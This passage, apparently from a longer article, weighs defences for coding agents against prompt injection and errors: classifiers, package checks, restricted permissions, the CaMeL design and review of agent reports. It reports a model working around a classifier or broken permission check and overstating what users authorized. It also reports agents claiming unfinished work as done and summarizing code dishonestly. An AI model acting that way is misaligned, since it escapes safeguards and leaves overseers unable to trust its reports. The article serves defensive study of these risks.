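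Claude Code now uses auto mode by default, which leaves most of these decisions to software. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks actions that look dangerous. In Anthropic's browser tests, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in this mode, compared with 2.6% without safeguards. The coding results include only the probes, so they don't show how well the combination protects a coding agent. The browser attacks were also developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

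When monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of responses, Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, worked around a classifier or a broken permission check to finish the user's task. In some of these cases, it overstated what the user had authorized.

### Checks on new packages

Installing a package should get a stricter check than most commands because it can bring in a stranger's code and run it immediately. Before running any command that adds a package the project doesn't already use, the harness can look up the package's age and publisher and ask the developer about anything unusual. Most tasks add no packages, so this would produce few prompts, and developers would be able to answer them.

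A check like this should catch a new package registered under a name that models tend to invent. It is weaker against an established package whose owner has turned malicious or lost control of the account. It also won't detect harmful code that the agent writes itself, or code that an approved package downloads later.

### Robust models or restricted permissions

People who expect models to become robust enough have some good evidence. In coding, fixed attacks that worked on many models now almost never work on the best ones. Anthropic also argues that attacking a model is much easier in its Shade tests than in real life, where attackers don't know the victim's exact task and risk detection with every failed attempt. And a robust model can keep its network connection and credentials, which make it more useful.

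The opposing view is that a low success rate does not guarantee safety. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the architecture, in which trusted and untrusted text reach the model together. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An attacker can also publish one poisoned file for thousands of agents to read, rather than make 200 attempts at one developer, so an attack that works once in 300 tries may be enough.

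Some designs offer a kind of guarantee. In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't take actions, so nothing in that text can add a step to the plan. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL provides provable security on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of jobs such as handling email. The design would be harder to apply to coding, because an agent fixing a bug can't plan all its steps before reading the code. What it reads determines where it looks next.

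The case for restricted permissions seems much stronger when the damage can't be undone, as with a leaked password. The published rates changed too much when the attacker improved for a team to rely on them alone, and some attacks don't involve the model's judgment at all. Keeping passwords out of a sandbox prevents it from leaking them, even if it has flaws.

Permissions do very little to prevent wrong code, though. An agent has to be able to edit the order service to do its job, and no sandbox can detect that it has edited the wrong version of `check_amount.py`. An attacker can exploit this too, since harmful code that the agent writes into the project, as in AIShellJack, could later run on a developer's machine outside any sandbox. A team depends on the model's understanding to avoid these mistakes and on whoever reviews the change to catch them.

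### Reviewing the change and the agent's report

A review protects the project only if it can stop the change. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection blocks the change. Agents produce more changes than people have time to read, so it makes sense to spend that time on risky files. Changes to instruction files, test set-up, build scripts and dependencies should get a close look even when they are one line long.

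The agent's claim to have finished is weak evidence that its work is correct. Jarmak cites an experiment with four models and 50 tasks in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of them. Passing tests are better evidence, but Jarmak asks separately whether the tests ran on this version of the code and whether they would fail on a wrong answer. In the order service, the outdated test command falls short on the first point. Tests that call `stages/check_amount.py` directly fall short on the second, because they would pass even though the service never uses that file. A test that sends an order with a total of −5 through `runner.py` would expose the mistake.

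Developers can also ask the agent to list what it didn't read or verify. This is more useful now that models are more honest about their work. Digital Applied quotes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized code dishonestly 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 4.6% of the time. But an honest agent can report only the gaps it has noticed, and it may leave out even those. The agents that worked around outdated paths usually didn't mention them.

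The harness records every file the agent opens and every command it runs, so it doesn't depend on the agent's memory. It could search the repository for the names of the edited files and list the files that mention them but that the agent never opened. For the order service, that list would include `pipeline_config.json`, and a reviewer who opened that file would see `legacy.check_amount`.
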